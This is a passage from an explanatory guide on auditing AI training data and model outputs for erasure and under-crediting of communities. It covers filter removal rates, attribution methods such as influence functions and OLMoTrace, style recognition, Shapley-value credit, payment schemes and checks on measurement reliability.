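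Some expected biases did not appear. Individuals' pages survived slightly more often than organisations', and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. The study left out race and gender, which people rarely state on these pages, and Lucy and colleagues point to other audits for those. One found that a quality filter like GPT-3's favoured school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Another found that a filter for image collections excluded more data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

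Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025, *What Are They Filtering Out?*) compared seven filters by counting mentions of named people in Common Crawl samples. They concluded that filters meant to remove harmful content affect women most. The removal rates support this, but the final column below, calculated from their counts, helps show how large the effect is.

| Filter | Mentions of Western women removed | Mentions of Western men removed | Women's share of all mentions afterwards |
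|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Blocklist used for C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.9% | 0.3% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 24.7% |

The blocklist lowered women's share by only 0.3 percentage points, and the quality filters raised it. Women were already underrepresented in the unfiltered pages, so fixing the harm filters would do little to raise their overall share, though it could matter for particular women. Pornographic actors were the Western women the harm filters removed most, and models were among the post-colonial women they removed most.

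Developers usually apply several filters in a row, so small differences can accumulate. If each of three filters keeps 97% of one group's pages and 90% of another's, the first group keeps 91% of its pages (0.97³) and the second 73% (0.90³). An evaluator should therefore report the loss at each step as well as the total.

### Whether names, licences and labels survive

Filters can keep a work's text but remove its author's name. C4's developers deleted any line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. This rule removes the byline "By Amina Yusuf" but keeps "All rights reserved." It applies to all authors equally but probably affects obscure ones more, because thousands of other pages name a famous author and perhaps none name an obscure one.

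An evaluator can measure whether a dataset preserves credit by choosing pages whose authors are known, searching the dataset for a distinctive sentence from each, and recording whether the author's name and licence are still attached. Suppose the dataset contains 150 pages by Indigenous writers and 150 comparable pages by other writers, and names survive on 60 of the first set and 105 of the second. Those survival rates, 40% and 70%, would be direct evidence that the data under-credits Indigenous writers before any model is trained on it.

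Licences also get lost when people copy and repackage whole datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited more than 1,800 datasets. According to *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026), the audit found wrong licences in over half of cases and no attribution information in over 70%. However, the initiative's own summary gives the 70% as the share of datasets with no licence listed on popular hosting sites. The missing licences are a serious gap, but they don't show that 70% of datasets lack their authors' names.

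A different problem in archives of Indigenous culture is that they often list the person who made a recording as its author. In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories on wax cylinders in Maine. If a catalogue lists Fewkes as the creator and a dataset copies that field, the dataset credits the wrong person even though no metadata was lost. Evaluators should record the performer, the community and the collector separately, and count credit to the collector alone as a failure.

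The Library of Congress, which holds the cylinders, now displays Traditional Knowledge labels with some of these recordings. Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous communities' control of their heritage, developed the labels, and each community adapts the wording. Communities can use a label to explain how to credit them, ask people not to use a recording commercially, or say that a song belongs to a certain season or ceremony. The labels are not licences and have no legal force of their own.

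Labels are also easy to lose because a label is often an icon beside a recording, with its text on another page. Software that extracts only the main text discards the icon, and a program that downloads only the audio never collects it. An evaluator can run the survival test on labelled items, checking for the community's name and for either the label's wording or a link to it.

More data is not necessarily better for this material, because a community may have wanted a recording left out, as with Indigenous websites that block crawlers. The worst result is that a restricted song remains in the data without its label. Adding performers' names can also be wrong, because some Aboriginal communities avoid naming people who have died. The community should decide what counts as correct credit before the evaluator starts scoring.

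### Testing safety measures on a community's own speech

Reclaimed slurs are difficult for safety measures to handle. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the group it targets says it, but a blocklist has no information about the speaker.

The test needs three sets of text: a community's own speech, including reclaimed words; similar speech by other people; and attacks on the community. Members of the community should choose or check the first set. The evaluator runs all three with the safety measure off and then on, changing nothing else. The results in the table are invented.

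| Text | Allowed with the measure off | Allowed with the measure on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community's own speech | 96% | 70% | −26 points |
| Similar speech by others | 97% | 94% | −3 points |
| Attacks | 90% | 15% | −75 points |

The measure stops most attacks, but the community loses 23 points more than everyone else does. An evaluator needs the second row to tell whether the measure is too strict in general or only for this community. Without the third row, a developer could get a perfect score by removing the measure.

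*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent audit, covers four filters for training data and three *guardrails*, which are separate models that block chatbot inputs and outputs they classify as unsafe. The blocklist used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Some of the flagged texts were ones human readers would have kept, including a film review that praised a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as the most compelling characters.

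These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the blocklist removes more of the sentences about a group. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group. If at least one filter flags 100 of the transgender sentences, and the blocklist flags 77 of those, the blocklist removes 7.7% of the total. If at least one filter flags 200 of the cisgender sentences, and the blocklist flags 97 of those, it removes 9.7%. The transgender sentences would then have the higher published rate, but fewer of them would be removed. An evaluator should divide the number of sentences the blocklist flags by all the sentences about a group, including those that no filter flagged.

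The blocklist's highest rate was for Central American mentions, at 99.3%. The study included regions with as few as 50 sentences, and repeated text from a single website could produce a rate that high, so it would be sensible to read the Central American sentences before drawing any conclusion about the region.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is good evidence that the filters make many mistakes, but the figure is not a reliable error rate because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed.

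Evaluators can run this test on any guardrail that its developer has released. With a commercial chatbot, they usually can't switch the safety measures off. Comparing an old version with a new one is a poor substitute, since the developer will have changed many other things too.

### Indirect tests for closed models

Most leading developers don't publish their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers did not release the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. Outsiders can still test whether a model has memorised particular works.

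Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 571 works of fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, and replaced the name with a blank. The missing name is almost impossible to guess from knowledge of English alone. One of the researchers got none right, and always answering "Mary" scored 0.6%. GPT-4 correctly filled in "Okonkwo" for a passage about planting yams in Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

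| Books | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| Global Anglophone fiction (from outside the US and UK) | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

The Pulitzer nominees are a fairer comparison for the novels by Black authors than the older novels are, because they come from roughly the same period. The older novels are out of copyright, and people have copied them all over the web. The gap between the nominees and the novels by Black authors is only 0.9 points, and with about 100 books in each category, one novel that GPT-4 had nearly memorised could account for all of it. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 memorised little of most modern literary fiction, but only weak evidence that it memorised less of Black authors' work than of their peers'.

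A low score also doesn't prove that a book was absent from the training data. Models mainly memorise text that appears many times in the data, so a book that appeared once may leave no detectable trace. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 books were in the data, and that a model passes the test for 100 of those and for none of the others. Then 900 books fail, and 400 of them were in the data, so failing the test lowers the probability that a book was present only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

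Passing the test doesn't prove that the model trained on the whole book, because study guides and reviews quote passages. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of web pages containing their text, as measured by Google results. For later books the correlation was 0.37. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both how often its text appears online and how well GPT-4 memorised it.

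*OWL* (2025) found a similar pattern in a later test that included translations. Accuracy was high for famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and close to zero for less prominent works. The masked-name test is therefore a better measure of whose work a model has memorised than of whose work a developer collected. It is still useful for studying credit, as long as the evaluator compares books with similar sales and publication dates.

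### What the EU's public summaries reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including closed ones, to publish a summary of their training content, using a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

Developers must identify the model, give the approximate size of the training data, and describe its sources by type, such as public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites and user data. For scraped websites, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected, with a lower requirement for small companies. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content.

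If a summary shows that a model's developer used C4, an evaluator could apply the findings of the C4 audits. The summary may also list a large news site or archive by name. But the form doesn't require a list of individual works or authors, or a count of what each filter removed from each group. A small community's website is likely to fall outside the top 10% of domains, so an evaluator can infer almost nothing from its absence from the summary.

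Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Enforcement can make the summaries more complete, but it can't add details that the form doesn't cover.

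### Credit for the people who label the data

Training data also contains the work of people who label examples, rate answers and moderate content. Developers use their judgements of what is toxic to train classifiers. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour in take-home pay to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

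Documentation often leaves out the workers who collect and label data. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used questionnaire for documenting data, includes questions about who collected the data and how much they were paid. But Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports follow the form of such templates while describing their filtering only vaguely. The passage they quote from the report on Google's Gemma model mentions classifiers but not the people whose labels trained them.

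Developers can give more credit to the people who label their data. OpenAI thanked many of its labellers by name in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and described the demographics of those who answered a survey. Deas and colleagues don't name their annotators but say they were native speakers with a background in linguistics, which credits their expertise and helps readers judge the results.

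To test for under-crediting, an evaluator can list everyone who contributed to a dataset and record whether the documentation gives their name, role, employer, location and pay. The evaluator should compare people who did similar work, because a gap between authors and labellers may reflect different contributions. It is much better evidence of under-crediting if a paper names the university students who labelled its data but describes the contractors in Nairobi only as "annotators". Workers should be able to decline to be named, since some content moderators have good reasons to stay anonymous.

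## Tracing an output back to the work it was trained on

Whether a work in the training data shaped a particular output depends on how the output would have differed if the developer had left the work out. *Training data attribution* tries to estimate this for every work in the data, usually by giving each one a score.

An evaluator first has to define the output and the work. The output could be one exact image or how often a model draws in a certain style, and the work could be one painting, everything by one painter or a whole tradition. The evaluator also has to decide how to measure a change. Many methods use the *loss*, a number for how badly the model predicts a given text or image. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion Attribution Score* that two models can have the same loss while predicting different things, just as guesses of 4 and 6 are equally far from 5, so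 they compare the models' predictions directly.

### Four kinds of method

The most direct method is for the developer to remove the work, train a second model in the same way and compare the two. This is rarely practical for large models. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, took about 150,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Testing 1,000 works one at a time would therefore take about 150 million hours.

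Another problem is that two models trained on identical data still differ by chance. Suppose 20% of a model's textile designs show a certain pattern, and this share varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If removing one weaver's design lowers the share by 0.1 points, an evaluator would need about 6,300 models trained with the design and 6,300 trained without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If removing a whole community's designs lowers the share by 10 points, three models of each kind would be enough. Retraining is therefore much better suited to questions about groups than about single works.

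Gradient-based methods estimate the result of retraining without doing it. An example's *gradient* describes how the model's parameters would have to change to predict that example better. These methods calculate the gradient for the output and for each training work, then measure how far each work's gradient agrees with the output's. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the output's gradient is (3, 1), work A's is (2, 1) and work B's is (−1, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives A a score of 7 (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) and B a score of 0. By this estimate, training on A pushed the model towards the output, while training on B made no difference.

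*Influence functions*, the best-known methods of this type, add a correction:

influence of a work = *g*(output)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(work)

Here *g* is a gradient and *H*, the *Hessian*, describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. The formula corrects for this curvature because the same push moves some parameters a long way and others hardly at all. *H* is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a point where no small change would improve the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that this is seldom true.

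In their own tests, Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to the same length so that a few odd documents can't dominate the results. The scores can then rank works, but they no longer measure how much each work changed the model, so they don't show each work's share of the credit.

Gradient methods take much less computation than retraining, but they still have to process the training works, so researchers often score only a sample. A random sample can easily miss small contributors. If it contains 2% of the data, a poet with three poems in the data has a 94% chance (0.98³) of being left out entirely. For their tests of individual facts, Sindlinger and colleagues took five million sentences and added the ones that mattered for each fact. An evaluator testing for credit should likewise add the works in question to the sample.

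In similarity search, software converts the output and every training work into lists of numbers that describe their features, then finds the works whose numbers are closest to the output's. This takes little computing power and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. However, it only measures resemblance, so an output and a training picture of the same bridge will score as similar even if the model learned what the bridge looks like from a different picture.

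Exact text matching is the easiest method for an outsider to try. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that searches the full training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these models, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word somewhere in the training data.
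2. It keeps the stretches made up of the least common words, up to a number equal to 5% of the answer's length in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, would keep 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and the answer.

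The average search took 4.5 seconds on a single machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage. Searches are this fast because the data is sorted in advance, like the words in a dictionary.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match is neither a citation nor evidence that the document caused the output. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Treating that match as a citation would have meant crediting the fan who wrote the piece.

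Step 3 can miss an original and retrieve copies instead. If 200 documents contain a proverb and only one is by the community the proverb comes from, the tool has a 5% chance of retrieving that document. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that Step 4 can also display a sentence that nobody wrote. If one document contains "the old woman wove the river" and another contains "wove the river into a blanket", the tool highlights "the old woman wove the river into a blanket" as a single match.

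Exact matching can fail when a text has been changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first 30 to 45 percentage points less often than a rival method did. Similarly, a folk tale retold with new names would probably match its source only in short, common phrases, and a translated one would not match.

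Ideas are even harder to trace by matching words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data in any of them. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision. A low figure was likely because the decision is very short, but an evaluator trying to trace a judgement to a philosophical tradition would still have had almost no matching text to work from.

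### Tests with a known answer

To test an attribution method, researchers need outputs whose sources they already know. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created such outputs for *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* by training Stable Diffusion a little further, either on one picture of an object or on a small set of pictures in one style, usually about seven. They then generated images of that object or in that style, which the added pictures must have influenced. They repeated this to produce more than 18,000 models and four million images.

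Each attribution method had to find the added pictures among a million others, and its score was the share of them that appeared in its top ten results. General-purpose image software found 19% to 55% of the object examples but only 17% to 23% of the examples used to teach the model a style. Guessing would find about 0.001%. Training the software on some of the known pairs improved its results. Software made to detect copies did badly because the generated images differed so much from the originals.

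These scores probably overstate how well the methods work. The added pictures came last in training and had an unusually strong influence, whereas an ordinary picture is one of hundreds of millions. When Wang and colleagues added 1,000 unrelated pictures at once, the results matched those of the main test less closely.

Wang and colleagues also convert similarity into percentages, which estimate how likely each picture is to have been one of the added examples. The percentages look like royalty shares, but a score of 40% does not mean that the picture contributed 40% of the image.

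Another test, the *linear datamodeling score*, checks whether the attribution scores predict what happens when a developer trains on different data. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) use it in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. They train models on many random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the works in each subset, and compare the ranking of those totals with the ranking of the models' measured outputs. For example, if works A, B and C score 5, 3 and 1, the subsets AB, AC and BC total 8, 6 and 4. The attribution method does perfectly if the model trained on AB produces the output most strongly, followed by the models trained on AC and then BC.

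On images generated by a small model, an established method scored about 15%, where 100% is a perfect match between the rankings. A variant by Zheng and colleagues scored about 24%, although they had no satisfactory theoretical explanation for the improvement. A score of 24% is still a poor basis for deciding how much to pay someone. Lin and colleagues have since reported higher scores with their own method.

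In one of the most careful tests on language models so far, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain property from the training text, such as those that identify Warsaw as the capital of Poland. They trained one model on the full text and another without those sentences, and looked for cases that only the full model got right. They then checked whether influence functions would pick out the removed sentences. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

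When a training sentence scores as influential but lacks the property being traced, the score could be a mistake, or the sentence could have helped the model indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that suggests some indirect help is real. Removing influential sentences that lacked the grammatical feature in question hurt the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. A search for the works behind a textile pattern might therefore correctly credit works that don't show the pattern.

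Results for larger models are less encouraging. Ruis and colleagues, whose work Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, found that the 500 most influential documents included any that supported the fact in question in only 30% to 55% of cases. The developers of TrackStar, one of the influence methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, found that keyword search was better than their method at finding documents that state a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search does better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

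This conflict may come partly from what the benchmarks count as correct. A document that states a fact isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from, so a method could miss that document and still correctly identify what influenced the model. The benchmarks also don't directly test credit for authors. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, covers choosing training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts.

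*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. As with reference distributions, evaluators should choose their methods in advance and publish the results from all of them.

### Recognising an artist's style

Many artists care more about imitation of their style than about copies of single pictures. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained software to compare styles while ignoring what a picture shows. They used 511,921 images whose captions named an artist, a medium or a movement. On a collection of 80,096 paintings by 1,119 artists, the closest match to a painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with about 0.09% for guessing. The software also beat 30 untrained people on an easier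 test.

The software's accuracy dropped sharply on generated images. When the prompt was simply "A painting in the style of" an artist, the closest match was by that artist 24.5% of the time. With prompts that real users had written, this fell to 5.7%. Possible causes of the drop include the software failing to recognise the style and the generator failing to reproduce it.

The case of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist whose name was popular in prompts, suggests that the generator is sometimes the cause. Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated him well, but version 2.1 did not. After their study, Somepalli and colleagues learned that the developer had reportedly excluded his work from the later version's training data. Comparing the two versions is similar to testing the effect of removing his work, but they also differed in other ways, so the exclusion may not explain the change.

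In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) examined the narrower question of whether software can tell which artist a user named in the prompt. Their benchmark has 1.95 million images and 110 artists. For images from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the best method picked the right artist out of 100 for 76% of images made with simple prompts and 41% of those made with complex ones. Prompts that named several artists were the hardest, and they are common. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney, 42% of those that named any artist named more than one.

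This benchmark is useful for enforcing a rule against using artists' names, but it doesn't measure the influence of training data. Su and colleagues found that two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, often ignored artists' names. A user can also get an artist's style by describing it without naming anyone.

Ren and colleagues provide the clearest example of a mismatch between how closely an output resembles earlier work and how much that work influenced it. They trained an image model almost entirely on photographs. In a check of 10,000 of its training pictures, they found 71 with some kind of art, but no paintings. They then trained it further on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. Raters preferred its imitations to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76% of the time, although Stable Diffusion did better with a different technique.

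The model must have learned each style mainly from the added paintings, since it had seen almost no other art. But when Ren and colleagues applied the attribution method from Wang and colleagues, the top matches for an image in the style of Roy Lichtenstein, the American pop artist, were ordinary photographs. The same thing happened with Matisse, while all five top matches for a Picasso-style image were paintings. The photographs probably contributed to the scenes, but a system that credited only the top match would have credited a photographer for Lichtenstein's style. These three examples were hand-picked, so they can't establish how often this happens.

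### Tracing dishes and clothes to the training text

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced cultural content instead of individual authors. They had OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, complete sentences about food and clothing, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing.

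For each dish or garment, Li and colleagues took all the training documents that mentioned it and calculated the share that strongly linked it to each culture. A document counted as a strong link if the item and the culture appeared close enough together and the document didn't mostly discuss other cultures. If one culture's share was much higher than the other cultures' shares, they concluded that the model had memorised that culture's link to the item.

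By this measure, 97 of the 110 cultures had at least one memorised dish, but only 45 had a memorised garment. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Yet memorised items made up on average only about 4% of food answers and less than 1% of clothing answers, while generic items such as chicken and jeans made up 79% and 91%. The share varied widely between cultures, and memorised dishes accounted for 42% of the answers about Mexico but none of those about Trinidad.

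This is good evidence that simplified answers go along with thin coverage in the training data. It is weaker evidence that thin coverage causes them, because Li and colleagues did not remove any of the documents and retrain the model. The method also counts a document toward a culture if it mentions that culture, whoever wrote it, so a tourist's blog post about Ghanaian food counts the same as a Ghanaian cook's.

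Its treatment of shared dishes is a more serious problem. Biryani is both an Indian and a Pakistani dish, but the study classed it as memorised for India, so when the model mentioned biryani for a Pakistani neighbour, it counted this as an Indian dish spreading to another culture.

The formula makes such results likely. To count as memorised, a culture's share usually has to be at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average across all the cultures the model connected with the item. Suppose the model mentions a dish for 30 cultures. If three of them share all the strong links equally, each is 3.0 standard deviations above the average and gets credit. If four share them equally, each is only 2.5 above, and none gets credit.

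### When several works teach the same thing

The same difficulty affects individual works. Suppose works A and B show the same weaving style, and a model can learn the style from either.

| Works in the training data | Can the model produce the style? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Suppose a model learned a style entirely from two works, A and B. Removing either one from the training data changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though removing both would remove the style. Shared traditions are especially exposed to this problem because their members learn from one another and make similar things.

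*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit differently. They credit each work with the change it makes when it is added to the training data, averaged over every possible order of adding the works. Whichever of A and B is added first supplies the style and the other adds nothing, so each work gets half the credit.

The idea still works when a model needs several examples. If it needs any ten of 40 equally useful works, removing one work changes nothing, but each is equally likely to be the tenth one added, so each gets 1/40 of the credit. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because 40 works have about a trillion possible subsets and calculating the exact values would require training a model on each one. Estimating the values from a sample of subsets usually still requires thousands of models.

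Shapley values also depend on what the evaluator counts as one contributor. Suppose the training data contains 99 designs by a community's weavers and one by a famous designer who copied their style, and that any one of the 100 would be enough to teach a model the style. If the evaluator counts each design separately, each gets 1% of the credit, so the community gets 99%. If the evaluator treats the community as one contributor and the designer as another, each gets half. If the designer's picture appears on 101 web pages and the evaluator counts every page as a separate work, the designer gets slightly more than half (101 of 200).

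The evaluator should therefore merge copies and decide on the groups before calculating anything. None of the three calculations takes into account that the designer copied the weavers. That information has to come from outside the training data.

Crediting individuals can miss a community's contribution even when the calculation is correct. If each weaver in a community has only 1% of the credit, every share may be too small for a method to detect. Some designs also belong to a community as a whole, so no individual has a claim to them.

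In the style study, the software often identified the right art movement but the wrong artist. It confused Claude Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who painted similar landscapes, and Picasso with Georges Braque, a fellow cubist. Confusing artists within a community would do no harm if the community wanted credit as a whole. But if a weaver invented a new pattern, crediting it to "the tradition" would under-credit that weaver. The community and its artists should decide whether community or individual credit matters before the evaluator chooses a score.

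An evaluator can test a community's contribution directly by training three models: one on all the data, one without the community's works, and one without an equal number of comparable works by other people. Members of the community then judge how many outputs show their style. As an invented example, suppose they recognise it in 24% of the first model's outputs, 9% of the second's and 23% of the third's. Removing the community's works lowered the rate by 15 percentage points, while removing the other works lowered it by one. That difference would be strong evidence of the community's influence if it held up over repeated training runs. Using small models or further training an existing one would make the test affordable, though the results might not carry over to the largest models.

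Even this test can give a community too little credit, because outsiders' imitations stay in the data. In another study that Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model could still handle such phrases because it had learned from related ones. Similarly, a model trained without a community's weaving could still learn the style from fashion photographs and museum gift shops. An evaluator could train a fourth model without the imitations to check whether the model learned the style from them or would have produced it anyway.

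### Whether little-known contributors fare worse

The tests described here don't settle whether attribution methods work worse for rare or little-known contributors, because their main results are averages over everyone. The choice of artists also limits the tests. Su and colleagues took their 100 main artists from names that users often put in prompts. Somepalli and colleagues started from a similar list and needed captions that named the style, so unsigned work and work by artists whom nobody names in captions was unlikely to be included.

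Su and colleagues kept ten less popular artists out of the training of their software, and chose them in a different way from their main 100. With simple prompts, the style software from Somepalli and colleagues identified these ten artists 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the main 100. The two figures can't be compared, because the software chose from only ten names for the smaller group and from 100 for the main one, so they don't show that less popular artists are easier to identify.

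Tracing may work less well for obscure artists. Training the best method on more prompts improved its accuracy for artists it had already seen but not for new ones. Somepalli and colleagues also tested prompts that named two artists, and the one whose style the model reproduced better usually dominated the image, though the test covered only five artists. If this pattern is general, an artist whose style the model has learned poorly will leave fewer traces in an image, even when the user asked for that style.

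The opposite is also possible, because a highly distinctive artist has no similar artists for the software to confuse them with, and no similar works in the training data to compensate if theirs are removed.

A fair test would adapt Wang and colleagues' method. The evaluator would choose well-known and little-known artists, train models further on the same number of pictures by each, and compare how often an attribution method finds those pictures. About 390 artists in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40%. The original model may already have learned the famous artists' styles, so the evaluator should first check how well it imitates each artist without the added pictures.

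Counting the outputs credited to each artist would be a poor substitute for this test, because false positives can outnumber correct matches for an artist whose work is rarely drawn on, as they can for a rare group. If 1,000 outputs draw on a famous artist and 20 on an obscure one, and the software confuses the two 10% of the time, it will credit the obscure artist with 118 outputs, of which only 18 draw on her work.

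### From influence to payment

Researchers, including Zheng and colleagues, often cite fair credit and pay for artists as a reason to develop attribution. But an attribution score is at most part of the case for paying someone.

| | Question | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Would the output change if the work had not been in the data? | Retraining, or estimates of its result |
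| Resemblance | Does the output look or read like the work? | Similarity search, text matching, human judges |
| Authorship | Who made the work, or whose tradition does it belong to? | Historical records and community knowledge |
| Right to payment | Does anyone owe money for its use? | Law, licences and agreements |

Resemblance, influence, authorship and a legal right to payment can each be present without the others. The fan fiction about hobbits resembled the model's answer, but this doesn't establish that it influenced the answer, and its author did not invent hobbits. A community may have originated a style that a model learned entirely from imitations, in which case the community has authorship without direct influence. A work can also have a clear author and strongly influence an output even though the law provides no right to payment, as with Indigenous cultural property in Australia.

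A payment scheme based on attribution could easily leave small contributors with nothing. Suppose a developer sets aside $1 million and divides it by attribution score. A hundred famous artists have 40% of the total, and 50,000 little-known artists have the other 60%. The famous artists get $4,000 each and the others $12 each. If the scheme has a minimum payment of $15, the 50,000 get nothing, even though they account for most of the influence.

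Collective payment would help. An organisation representing 2,000 of the little-known artists could collect $24,000 for them and could also receive money for designs that belong to no individual. The group would first have to agree on who may speak for it.

The developer could also pay everyone whose work is in the data the same amount, which in this example is about $20 each. This would pay for works that had no effect on any output, and the famous artists would object. But the developer would need only a reliable list of what the data contains. Because current methods often miss the works a model learned a style from, payment for inclusion is probably safer for small contributors than payment by attribution score.

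Neither scheme replaces consent from communities that wanted their work kept out of the training data.

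## Checking a result before acting on it

A developer might retrain a model, loosen a filter or divide a payment fund based on an evaluation, so a wrong result can harm the people the evaluator wanted to help. Social scientists have standard checks for measurements of constructs, and Jacobs and Wallach adapted them to computer systems that score or rank people in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). Some checks concern *reliability*, which is whether the same measurement would give the same result again. The others concern validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree, so passing a check makes a result more believable but never certain.

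### Agreement and stability

Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between annotators because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. But most tests of erasure need it, because someone has to judge whether a summary plays down a person's role or a description reduces a city to its economy.

The percentage of cases on which annotators agree can be misleading when erasure is rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 summaries and each marks 50 as erasure, but only 10 are marked by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 910 that neither marked, or 92% of the summaries. If each had marked 50 at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, so the annotators hardly agree on what erasure is. A common cause is a vague definition, which hiring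 more annotators won't fix.

High agreement among annotators isn't enough either, because they can share a systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models, points out that random errors make a measurement unreliable while systematic errors make it invalid. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the example of canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a model may confuse with Ethiopian injera. Annotators who have never seen canjeero would all agree in accepting a picture of injera as correct.

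The next check is to repeat the test later. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A system that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the fault was probably in the measurement.

With AI systems, a changed result is harder to interpret because the model itself may have changed. Keeping the old outputs helps because annotators can score them again. Suppose a test finds omissions in 22% of answers in March and 31% in June. In June, the annotators also rescore the March answers, without knowing which month each answer came from, and now find omissions in 30% of them. Almost all of the increase therefore came from stricter scoring rather than a change in the model.

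A result should also hold when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Balestri's result failed this check because the share of men changed so much across four near-identical image prompts. Results this unstable can support a claim about one wording, but not about how a system depicts people in general.

### A second method and a control

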